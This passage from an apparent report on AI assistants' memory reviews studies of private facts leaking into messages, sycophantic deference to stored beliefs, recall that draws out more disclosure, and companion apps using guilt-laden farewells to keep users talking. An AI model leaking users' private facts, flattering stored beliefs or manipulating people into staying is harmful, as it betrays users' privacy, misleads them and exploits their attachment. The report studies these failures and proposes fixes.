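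Two participants judged a resurfaced fact by its relevance to the task. One of them also wanted the assistant to indicate where the fact came from and why it was using it now: "I'm bringing it up now because of that reason". But relevance wasn't always enough. The same participant wanted the assistant to forget some health questions altogether, and another was annoyed by warnings about disability benefits that were arguably relevant but told them nothing new.

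The opposite complaint was also common. Five of the 12 participants had told an assistant about a physical limit and later received advice that ignored it. One participant with muscular dystrophy told an assistant they felt unwell, and it replied, "Why don't you get up and take a walk?" Making the assistant use its memory less in response to drift would make this problem worse.

The interviewer suggested a switch on each message that would control whether the assistant remembered it. Of the eight people who discussed the idea, four rejected it. One said it was hard to know in advance when a fact would matter: "Can you define when those occur? I can't define that." This is a strong argument for judging relevance when the assistant is about to use a fact, even if the user has already agreed to let it store that fact.

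With only twelve participants, many of them experienced with technology, the study can't show how often assistants make these mistakes. The interviewer, who is disabled herself, sometimes offered her own experiences as examples, which may have prompted participants to mention similar ones. But the participants clearly described what good recall would require, and larger tests of models have found both kinds of failure.

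### Messages to other people

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model writes to someone else on a user's behalf. They invented ten people with an average of 147 stored facts each, about subjects such as money, health, housing, legal trouble and relationships. The model received all of a person's facts along with a task, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease, and wrote the message.

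To decide which facts belonged in each message, the researchers had GPT-5 answer as three kinds of people: one very protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. They kept a label only if all three agreed. In a typical task, about seven facts were necessary and 84 were inappropriate.

They then measured violations and completeness. A violation is a fact that the model revealed at least once in a task where it didn't belong, across all the tasks and five attempts at each. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the model included. They needed both measures because a model that revealed nothing would have no violations but be useless.

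| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

For example, models leaked a suspended nursing licence in a message to a landlord and a change in blood-pressure medication in a letter to a financial aid office. The second leak is very similar to mentioning an antidepressant in a cover letter. Models also tended to choose the right subject but share too much about it, such as giving a financial aid office financial details it didn't need.

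The 25% rate is the share of facts that leaked at least once across many messages, not the share of messages that contained a leak. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. If a fact has a probability p of appearing in any one message, and the messages are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that chance is 33% after 40 messages. Finding no leak in one cover letter therefore gives a user little assurance about the next 40.

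Telling GPT-5 to put privacy first reduced the leaks, but the model also left out more of what the task needed. Reasoning before answering helped more in a test on one Qwen model, with almost no loss of completeness. Training can either reduce or increase leaks. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small model leaked about 26% of facts after 48 tasks, but less than 5% after training on which facts suit which setting. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can make it share private details more freely, such as by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

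*CIMemories* has weaknesses as a test. Its people are invented, and a model supplied the labels. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) did not use it in its main experiments because many of the memories make sense only alongside others and much of the published data has no labels. Some labels are probably missing on purpose, since *CIMemories* discarded those on which the three personas disagreed.

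### Replies to the user

Most recall happens in replies to the user, where an irrelevant fact is usually a nuisance rather than a disclosure. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how models use memories in these replies, with 500 sets of memories, each paired with a question. In 200 sets, some memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life, and the model failed if those memories affected its answer. Another 200 contained a belief or something about the user's identity, and the question called for a neutral answer. In the last 100, the model needed the memories to answer well. The table gives failure rates for nine of the 18 models.

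| Model | Used an irrelevant memory | Deferred to a stored belief or identity | Failed to make full use of a relevant memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 88% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 84% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 100% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 99% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
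| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 98% | 17% |

The researchers built the test to be hard, using an automated search that generated variations on each case and favoured those that most reliably made a few models fail. For the first two columns, they also asked each question three times and counted a failure if any answer was bad. The failure rates are therefore much higher than a user would see in ordinary chats, and are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what will happen to the sample entry.

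Both benchmarks also predate the models that the main assistants now use. *CIMemories* includes nothing newer than GPT-5, and the newest models in *PersistBench* are from the generation of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3. Current models may do much better, particularly at ignoring irrelevant facts, where GPT-5.2 was already far ahead of most others.

The exact rates are likely to become outdated sooner than the comparison between the columns. GPT-4o rarely used an irrelevant memory but often failed to use a relevant one, while Gemini 3 Pro rarely missed a relevant memory but often used an irrelevant one. Across all the models, avoiding irrelevant memories was only weakly related to using relevant ones. Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well at both, so a developer doesn't have to accept one failure to avoid the other.

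Filtering memories by similarity, however, did force a choice between avoiding irrelevant memories and using relevant ones. Pulipaka and colleagues used embeddings to select only the memories closest in meaning to the question. As they made the filter stricter, the average rate of irrelevant recall fell from 50% to 0%, but failure to use relevant memories rose from 20% to 97%. A question about waking at four in the morning may share little wording or meaning with a note about an antidepressant, although a doctor would connect them at once. Having a second model choose the memories was a better compromise, reducing irrelevant recall from 50% to 31% while raising the rate of missed memories from 19% to 27%.

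### How remembered beliefs encourage agreement

Models deferred to users' stored beliefs far more often than they used irrelevant facts. Pulipaka and colleagues call this deference memory-induced sycophancy. Memories often come with wording that encourages the model to personalise its answer, so a note about what the user believes can work like an instruction to give the answer the user would prefer.

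The researchers found three common forms of failure: the model may agree with a recorded opinion, confirm the user's picture of themselves, or defer to expertise the user has claimed. Removing the memories substantially reduced failures, so the models' ordinary tendency to agree doesn't explain all of them. Using a second model to filter memories barely helped, perhaps because a belief about a subject looks relevant to a question about that subject.

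The danger with the sample entry is what the system might have added to it. If memory contained the line "Feels better without antidepressants" and the writer later asked whether stopping suddenly can disturb sleep, the model might play down withdrawal to fit the note. A stored remark that Sam is controlling could bias every later answer about the relationship, adding to the model's tendency to side with whoever is telling the story. The writer might mistake these answers for independent opinions because they said neither thing in the current chat.

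A carefully tuned prompt gave the best balance among the instructions the researchers tried. Its instructions were to sort memories by relevance and never treat a user's beliefs as facts. Storing beliefs as dated quotations, like the proposed note about the antidepressant, would probably help too.

### How recall makes people disclose more

Both benchmarks give each model a fixed set of memories. In real use, the assistant's replies affect what people say next, and so what the system stores. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, October 2026) studies this effect in long simulations.

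They created 300 simulated users from US Census Bureau survey records. Each user had 24 attributes, including age, occupation, income, marital status, disability and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users. Four other models took turns as the assistant: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and the open-weight models DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

Each user had 80 sessions with the assistant, each about an everyday request and lasting up to ten turns. After every session, the assistant's model wrote a summary and added it to a record. The assistant could read this record during later conversations in one condition but not in the other. Both conditions used the same users and requests, so any difference between the records came from how recall changed the conversations.

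After every fifth session, the model read the full record and guessed all 24 attributes. The researchers defined leakage as:

> leakage = (1/N) × Σₚ Σₐ wₐ cₚₐ

Here N is the number of users, and cₚₐ is 1 if the model guessed attribute a of user p correctly and 0 if it guessed wrongly or gave no answer. The weights wₐ sum to 1. Overlapping attributes, such as personal and household income, get less weight so that one disclosure doesn't count several times.

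By the last session, average leakage was 59.3% with memory and 53.3% without it. The gap was between five and eight percentage points for each model and generally grew over time. Early on, memory sometimes reduced leakage, probably because users had less to explain and wrote less. Another model rated the replies with memory as more helpful and much more consistent with what the user had said before.

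Six points is a modest difference. More than half of the attributes could be guessed even when the assistant never used its memory, so most of the exposure comes from what people write anyway. The extra six points are more interesting because they arose without anyone trying to extract information.

Kaneko and colleagues traced the difference to a loop with three steps:

1. The assistant repeats a remembered fact, asks the user to confirm it, or assumes it in the advice.
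2. The user confirms the fact or lets it pass.
3. The system records the exchange, which makes the fact more likely to come up again.

In one example, a user mentioned changing shifts. In a later session, the assistant assumed the user worked shifts. The user agreed and added a new detail, which the system then saved.

Several results support this account. In their opening messages, users disclosed attributes at about the same rate with or without memory. After the assistant had replied, 18.5% of user messages with memory stated or confirmed an attribute, compared with 12.1% without it. With memory, 38% of the assistant's replies repeated or assumed something from an earlier session.

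The researchers then tested whether each round of the loop made the next more likely. They continued the conversations for ten more sessions while another model removed every mention of certain attributes from the assistant's replies. They had already measured how much removing a mention changed the user's next message. Disclosure fell 2.3 times as much as it would have from that effect alone, which suggests that a single mention also leads to later ones.

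### Why the user can't easily stop the loop

Almost any reaction adds something to the record, even correcting the assistant or refusing to answer, which a user might expect to stop this. Suppose the assistant answers the sleep question with advice for "you and your husband", although the writer has never said whether they are married or whether Sam is a man.

| What the writer does | What the record may gain |
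|---|---|
| Goes along with it: "We do go to bed at the same time." | Apparent confirmation that the writer has a husband |
| Corrects it: "We're not married." | The writer's real marital status |
| Refuses: "I'd rather leave my relationship out of this." | A hint that the subject is sensitive |
| Ignores it | The assistant's guess, which may return in a later reply |

Refusing to answer is less protective than it seems because people don't refuse at random. When simulated users were told not to state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss insurance 14 percentage points more often than those who had it. The gap for citizenship was 19 points. After a refusal, the model's next guess leaned towards the more sensitive answer, which exposed some users and mislabelled others.

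A user's silence is a problem mainly when the assistant is wrong. The assistant repeated few incorrect facts, but users often didn't correct them, and the system recorded them as true. People also let errors pass in ordinary conversation, since someone who wants help with sleep has little reason to stop and argue about the word "husband".

The researchers got better results by telling the assistant not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm an attribute in its replies unless the user raised it. On the two open-weight models, leakage fell to about the level without memory. For Qwen3.8-27B, for example, it was 56% with ordinary memory, 51% with the instruction and 50% without memory. Helpfulness stayed the same, and the replies kept most of their improvement in consistency.

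Removing personal details from the users' messages also reduced leakage but lost nearly all of that improvement, and removing them from the stored summaries lost most of it. The instruction probably did better because the assistant could still use the full history of the user's projects and preferences. It gave the user fewer personal facts to confirm.

### What a simulation can show

One model simulated all 300 users, and real people may be more guarded, more talkative or more easily annoyed. The main result held when a different model simulated them, but two models can be unrealistic in the same ways. The users' attributes were also fairly ordinary facts that stayed fixed throughout, whereas a lapse in medication can end within days. The study doesn't show how people respond when an assistant brings up a secret.

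The researchers also ran a pilot with eight people, who each had 30 conversations with DeepSeek V4-Flash about matters in their own lives. Memory was on for five sessions, then off for five, and so on. The participants knew the researchers were interested in eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and had been told not to state any of them.

By the end, the model had correctly guessed between three and six of the eight attributes for each person. For all eight people, more attributes first became guessable with memory on than with it off. For seven of them, the model correctly guessed at least one attribute that they didn't recall stating. When the assistant mentioned an attribute, participants didn't object about 80% of the time.

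This is good evidence that the effect occurs with real people, not only with simulated users. But eight people are too few to estimate its size, and they used only one model. The researchers also didn't record the participants' true attributes, so we can't tell from the pilot whether wrong guesses became fixed in the assistant's memory, as they did in the simulation.

### What the companies publish

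Anthropic, OpenAI and Google explain what their assistants may store in much more detail than when an assistant should mention it. Their published rules are uneven in how they cover relevance, where the information came from, and unwarranted assumptions.

| Company | Main published rule on using memory | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep sensitive topics out of memory unless the user opts in | How Claude should raise a sensitive fact after the user has opted in |
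| OpenAI | Use past context when it is likely to improve the answer | Whether a useful fact may still be unwelcome |
| Google | Avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive data, but discuss it if asked | Whether a related question counts as asking |

Anthropic relies mainly on limiting storage. Some subjects, including criminal history and immigration status, never enter Claude's memory even if the user turns on sensitive topics, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). The setting doesn't apply retroactively, according to Anthropic's help page. If the writer turned it on after Claude declined to save the antidepressant, memory still wouldn't contain the original mention. This keeps the antidepressant out of the cover letter, but the answer about sleep could lack its most useful fact unless Claude searched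 the old chat.

Outsiders can't easily check what instructions Claude receives about recall. Anthropic's *System prompts* publishes one version of the core instructions, and only some chats use that version. In September 2026, Claude told Willison that its notes on memory are in separate blocks outside the published text. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but Willison also concluded that crucial parts of them remain unpublished.

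In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI says that personalisation should never override any principle ranked above "guideline", the document's lowest level. That should stop a stored belief from overriding the rule against misleading the user, for example, but it doesn't cover how to handle a true but private fact. A researcher extracted a memory template from ChatGPT in 2025, and Mireshghallah and colleagues used it in their test. The template described memories as knowledge that "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". Such wording encourages a model to use whatever it remembers, although OpenAI has since rebuilt the memory system and may have changed the wording.

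Google's rule is the closest to the instruction that worked in the simulations, because both limit what the assistant assumes. But the rule covers only sensitive data, and a guess that Sam is a husband might not count as sensitive. Google also comes closest to telling users where its information came from. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* says Gemini will try to explain which connected source it used, and that users can ask if it doesn't.

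Publishing a good rule evidently doesn't ensure that the model will follow it, and the company is unusually frank about what can go wrong. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes "tunnel vision", such as planning an entire trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them. It also reports that Gemini can mistake a relative's interests for the user's, suggest an anniversary dinner after a divorce, and repeat an error a week after the user corrected it. The tunnel vision and the confusion with relatives are much like the over-anchoring and misattribution that the disabled participants described.

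### Answering the sleep question

The research gives conflicting guidance on how to use the note about the antidepressant. One interview participant wanted the assistant to explain why it was bringing something up, but the simulations suggest that people disclose more when the assistant names a remembered fact. Mentioning the antidepressant could also expose the secret if Sam is nearby.

An open question avoids most of this conflict. Kaneko and colleagues treat "Are you still off the antidepressant?" as a mention, because it asks the user to confirm a remembered fact. They don't count a general question about medication. The assistant could therefore write:

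> "Have you started, stopped or changed the dose of any medication in the past couple of months? That can disturb sleep for weeks, and a pharmacist could tell you whether that's a likely cause for you. Caffeine, alcohol and worry are other common causes."

This gives the writer useful information even if they don't reply. It also works if the note is out of date, because it doesn't assume they are still off the tablets.

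On its own, though, the question wouldn't show the writer that a memory prompted it. A small label under the reply, such as "Used a private note", could show this while keeping the note's contents hidden until the writer opens it. Such labels are especially useful because assistants often hold more than their memory pages show, as *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) found. Anyone looking at the screen could still learn from the label that a private note exists, so the writer should be able to turn it off.

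If the writer answers "no", they may have forgotten, restarted the tablets or decided not to discuss them. The assistant shouldn't contradict them with the note. It could ask once, "You have a private note from May that might be relevant. Would you like me to use it here?" If they decline, it should carry on with the other causes.

A more serious risk would justify being direct. Suppose the writer asks whether to try St John's wort, a herbal remedy that can interact dangerously with many antidepressants. The assistant should say that a note from May mentions an antidepressant, and that the writer should check with a pharmacist before taking the remedy if they have restarted the antidepressant or recently stopped it. A vague question would be too easy to miss, and the resulting harm could be much worse than the embarrassment of seeing the antidepressant mentioned.

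## Can an assistant that listens and remembers make people dependent?

Suppose that by late June, the writer of the sample entry is writing to the assistant every night, mostly about Sam. The assistant has the earlier fights in memory, so the writer can carry on from the night before. A friend would need reminding of the background and might be tired of the subject. Based on its tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI warned that a model that completes tasks and remembers key details creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence" (quoted in AllSides, 2024).

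Dependence is better judged by whether the writer could stop, and by what they did with their troubles before they had the assistant, than by how often they write. Plenty of people keep a nightly diary, so writing every night doesn't prove that someone is dependent.

### Use, attachment, dependence and displacement

Researchers measure four things that people often run together.

| | Meaning | A sign in the writer's case | Usual measure |
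|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | A lot of time or messages | An hour every night | Usage logs |
| Attachment | An emotional bond | Sadness when the conversation ends | Ratings of closeness, or of sadness at parting |
| Dependence | Reliance that is hard to reduce, or that displaces other support or the person's own judgement | Deciding to stop and failing | Ratings of distress without the chatbot, of needing it, and of compulsive use |
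| Displacement | Use that replaces contact with people | No longer phoning a friend after a fight | Reports of whom people saw and for how long |

A person can have any of these without the others. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study of companion-app users that found a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use. Displacement doesn't require attachment, as when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of ringing their mother.

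Questionnaires on attachment and dependence overlap, which makes studies hard to compare. Some researchers count distress at being separated from a chatbot as attachment, while others count it as dependence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which concluded that the studies show neither true psychological attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. A high score on one of these questionnaires isn't a diagnosis, though the bonds can still matter to people.

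### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known trial. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned the topics. One group could discuss anything, another got a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, and a third got a daily impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped technology.

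The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The first table below compares these outcomes across the randomly assigned groups, and the second shows how they varied with how much time people chose to spend.

| Randomly assigned difference | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal prompts rather than any topic | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
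| Professional voice rather than text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice rather than text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

| Not randomly assigned | Loneliness | Contact with people | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More time per day with the chatbot | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

People given personal prompts ended up lonelier but less dependent than people who talked about whatever they liked, though both differences were tiny. The differences also aren't due to random assignment alone, because the researchers adjusted for the time people spent, which the assignment itself affected. People talked for about four minutes a day by text and six with the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can distort a comparison.

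Reporters tend to quote the figures for heavy use, but these are weaker evidence about cause. The people who talked longest may have done so because they were getting lonelier. Fang and colleagues controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for later changes, such as a break-up in the second week.

Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, and so did contact with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Participants used it for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, and after the first week their emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. We can therefore learn little from the trial about someone who writes for an hour each night.

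Among people who used the chatbot for longer, impersonal conversations were associated with more emotional dependence than open-ended ones. This result counts against simply treating journaling as risky and spreadsheet work as safe.

### When an AI behaves like a friend

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested friendliness more directly. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, across five levels. The warmest version joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and expressed investment in the relationship, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

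The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to use one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional and personal lives or UK policy. The table shows differences in points on 0-to-100 scales.

| Outcome | Warm rather than cold model | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
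| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The researchers also asked people each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was six points higher with the warm models.

Emotional topics increased reliance more than warmth did, which seems to contradict the MIT and OpenAI result. The questionnaire probably explains this. Kirk measured reliance by asking people whether they wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or advice. Someone who talks about their marriage will say yes more often than someone who talks about tax policy, and they can do so without being dependent on the AI.

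The attachment brought no clear benefit. After a month, the warm models had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health, and people who had discussed emotional topics were 0.06 standard deviations worse off emotionally than those who had discussed politics. People rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only four points more in the twentieth.

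Kirk and colleagues found that, over the month, 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from the AI while coming to like it less. They call this a signal of dependency forming and compare it to addiction, in which people can want something more as they enjoy it less. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm model rather than politics with a cold one.

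That estimate is less alarming than it sounds, because even slight changes in both ratings can fit the pattern, which depends only on whether each went up or down. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week of the month-long experiment, when people were about to lose access, and it is normal to be a little sad at that point.

In the trial, attachment peaked with moderately warm models, at 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and fell at the warmest setting, perhaps because people found it off-putting. The researchers placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28. People can therefore become attached to an assistant even if its developers didn't build it as a companion app.

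### Do chatbots make people less lonely?

In short experiments, talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, according to Moen's (2026) review of the evidence, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, on a wellbeing app's website.

Trials that last for weeks have had less encouraging results. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned nearly 300 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI companion, or write one sentence a day in a journal. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) reports that after two weeks, only those who had texted a person were less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal.

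*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games over three weeks and found no significant overall change in social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reported that, four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. The trial had 183 participants and could have missed a small effect, but the result gives some reason to doubt the claim that companion chatbots are unusually addictive.

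Longer studies have been observational. Moen describes one that tracked more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. People who used social chatbots more became lonelier later, and lonelier people went on to use them more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with people. But nearly two-thirds didn't answer the second survey, which the researchers could only partly correct for.

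The strongest evidence that AI assistants displace human contact comes from a study in which most participants (84%) used AI mainly for productivity rather than company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who gave them up for two weeks became slightly less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness lasted at least two weeks after they went back to AI. Some participants said they had asked other people for help they would normally have sought from AI.

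This finding complicates the idea that practical help is safe. If the assistant drafts the writer's message to a landlord and explains a rash on the writer's arm, the writer loses two small reasons to talk to someone. The writer could end up with fewer people to tell about Sam, even though few would call this emotional dependence.

An AI could also make time with other people less satisfying. In one of their studies of sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used an agreeable AI spent as much time with others as before but enjoyed it less.

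### What memory adds

CareCall, a Korean service in which an AI telephones socially isolated people to ask about their health, was an early example of an AI that remembered what people disclosed. *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* (2022) describes an early memory system for the service that replaced outdated notes. For example, if someone mentioned back surgery, the note "Had back surgery" would replace one saying they had no particular health issues.

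In 2024, Eunkyung Jo and colleagues examined 1,252 logs from CareCall, a chatbot, and interviewed nine users. They found that memory led people to disclose more about their health and made the chatbot feel familiar. But it also raised privacy concerns, and follow-up questions about chronic conditions were awkward because the answers rarely changed. The study covered a public service in use and didn't measure dependence.

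Two later trials randomly switched memory on or off. In Kirk's trial, half the participants talked to a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They rated the AI's memory at 84 out of 100, while the other half rated it at 33. Memory didn't change how likeable, engaging or helpful participants found the AI, or their emotional and social health. It did make the AI seem slightly more like a friend than a tool, by three points, and slightly more conscious, but warmth had a much larger effect on both. Among models without memory, the warmer ones seemed to remember more.

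The other trial, from Google DeepMind, is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). For five days, 992 people talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. A third used a model with memory, a third used one that was given their answers to a long questionnaire, and a third used one with no personal information.

People felt closer to the model each day, but memory didn't make that closeness grow faster. It also didn't make people rate their conversations as more intimate. But the researchers also counted the personal facts, feelings, opinions and experiences in people's messages, and that number rose faster with memory. People may have been telling the assistant more without noticing. This fits the simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, where recall led to further disclosures. The effect was small, and the researchers hadn't planned this test in advance.

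Akbulut and colleagues also tested over-reliance by asking participants to accept or reject the AI's suggestions for new uses of a household object. Some suggestions were impossible, and participants whose AI had memory accepted no more of those than the others did. This is a sensible test of whether people trust an AI too much, but it has little to do with whether they come to depend on one for emotional support.

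No published trial appears to have tested whether memory makes people dependent, meaning that they can't cut down or have stopped turning to anyone else. The two closest trials suggest that memory matters less than warmth or repeated use. They lasted five days and four weeks, and participants were paid to talk about topics from a list. Someone with a year of entries about their marriage has much more to lose by leaving than those participants did, since they would have to explain it all again to a new assistant or friend. If they could easily export the entries, they would have less to repeat, at least to another assistant.

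### How therapists let go and apps hold on

Therapists expect some clients to depend on them and don't treat this as a failure. A client in crisis may need to. If the dependence continues, the therapist raises it in a session, perhaps by asking what the client thinks would happen if they made a decision alone. The days between sessions also help, because the client has to try things without the therapist.

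Therapists also plan how treatment will end. In the time-limited therapy that the psychiatrist James Mann described in 1973, the client and therapist agree at the start on 12 sessions and a final date. Other therapists leave the date open but review progress and space out the last few sessions. Either way, both know that the client should eventually manage without the therapist.

An app has no such moment unless its developer adds one. The table lists four common ways of bringing people back.

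| Feature | How it could affect the writer | A better version |
|---|---|---|
| Streak, a count of days in a row | Missing a night feels like losing something | A total that never resets |
| Reminder | The writer returns on a night when they had nothing to say | A reminder the writer sets, which stops after a month unless renewed |
| Unsolicited check-in | "How are things with Sam?" revives a fight the writer had put aside, and Sam may see it on the phone | A follow-up only when the writer asks for one |
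| Emotional appeal at goodbye | The writer feels guilty about going to bed | "Goodnight." |

Someone who wants to build a writing habit may need reminders. But check-ins are riskier when memory guides them, because the system could learn which messages a lonely person finds hard to ignore. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of companion systems, describes one called Miru that is told to remember a user's emotional triggers, habits, and responses to earlier messages.

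The emotional appeals are the best documented. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues had GPT play a user on six companion apps and, after four exchanges, say something like "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressed the user to answer a question, or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. Others hinted at something the user would miss or described physically holding the user back.

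Five of the six companion apps used manipulative farewells. In experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that these farewells kept people talking longer, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. A developer who looked only at time spent would count that as a success. The sixth app let people leave without manipulative farewells, so a companion app can work without them.

These were companion apps, and a general assistant is less likely to plead with users to stay. But an assistant that ends every reply with another question also prolongs the conversation, though more politely. When someone writes about a fight, one follow-up question may be kind, but by the sixth the assistant is keeping them awake.

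### What OpenAI measures

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, Platformer reported. Earlier research by OpenAI and MIT had found that emotional conversations were rare and came mostly from a small group of users, according to the MIT Media Lab.

The percentage is low partly because it includes everyone who asks for recipes and computer code. The rate among people who use ChatGPT as a diary could be far higher, and OpenAI hasn't published it.

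OpenAI also tests its models for emotional reliance, using another model to check whether replies break its policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The test became part of OpenAI's standard pre-release checks with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18. The test cases are deliberately difficult, so the scores don't measure how often models go wrong in ordinary chats.

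This is worth testing, but the test measures a model's replies, not their effect on people. A model could pass every case while someone writes to it for three hours a night, because no single reply would be the problem. OpenAI could learn more by asking a sample of frequent users every few months whether they had tried to cut down, whether they had succeeded, and who else they had talked to. It could then publish the answers for each new model.

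### Writing about Sam every night

An assistant can't tell from the number of entries whether the writer is dependent, so it should ask. After responding to that night's entry, it could add:

> "You've written about Sam on 18 of the last 21 nights. Is that helping, or has it started to feel like something you have to do?"

Asking about the pattern is a good use of memory, because the writer may not have noticed it. The assistant should ask once, on a fairly calm night, and accept the answer. If the writer says it helps, the assistant can leave the matter alone unless something changes, for example if the writer mentions no longer seeing their friends.

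If the writer is uneasy about relying on the assistant, it can suggest agreeing on an end point, as a therapist might. The writer might decide to write about Sam three nights a week for a month, then look back at whether anything is better. The assistant should still answer on the other nights, since the plan belongs to the writer. It can also help with whatever the writer keeps returning to in the entries. If the writer feels safe with Sam, it might help them work out one thing to say to Sam in their own words.

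The assistant's ordinary replies can also encourage dependence. They don't have to end with a question, and the assistant shouldn't say that it missed the writer or looks forward to tomorrow.

Some people will object that this advice is easy to follow only for those with friends. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, one participant was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". If an assistant tells someone in that position to reach out to loved ones, they could take it as confirmation that even the software wants to be rid of them.

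The objection holds for refusals and stock referrals, such as the 3:30 a.m. reply that a psychologist called abandonment. The trials don't show that cutting off an isolated person helps them, and the people who gave up AI in Zhao's experiment had mostly been using it for work.

But isolated people may also have the most to lose if the assistant is all they have. *Social Junk Food* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* which found that users who disclosed more to AI companions had lower well-being, most clearly when they had few people in their lives. This doesn't show that confiding lowered their well-being, since unhappy people may confide more. Still, the assistant's most open users may also be in the most trouble, which is a reason to want someone else to know what they are going through.

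The assistant can keep listening and still help the writer find that person. It doesn't have to be a close friend. The students in British Columbia felt less lonely after texting a stranger, although they had researchers to find one for them, and the writer doesn't. So the assistant has to suggest something smaller and more specific than "reach out". If the writer says, "You're the only one I can tell," it could answer:

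> "You can keep telling me. It's a lot to carry with nobody else knowing, though. Has there ever been someone you could tell even a small part of it to?"

Someone who confides in an assistant may not have told anyone else. If they are going to talk to a pharmacist or prescriber about their antidepressant, the assistant could help them add a sentence about how things have been at home. The pharmacist or prescriber could then be the first person to hear some of what they confided.

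## Who else can read the record?

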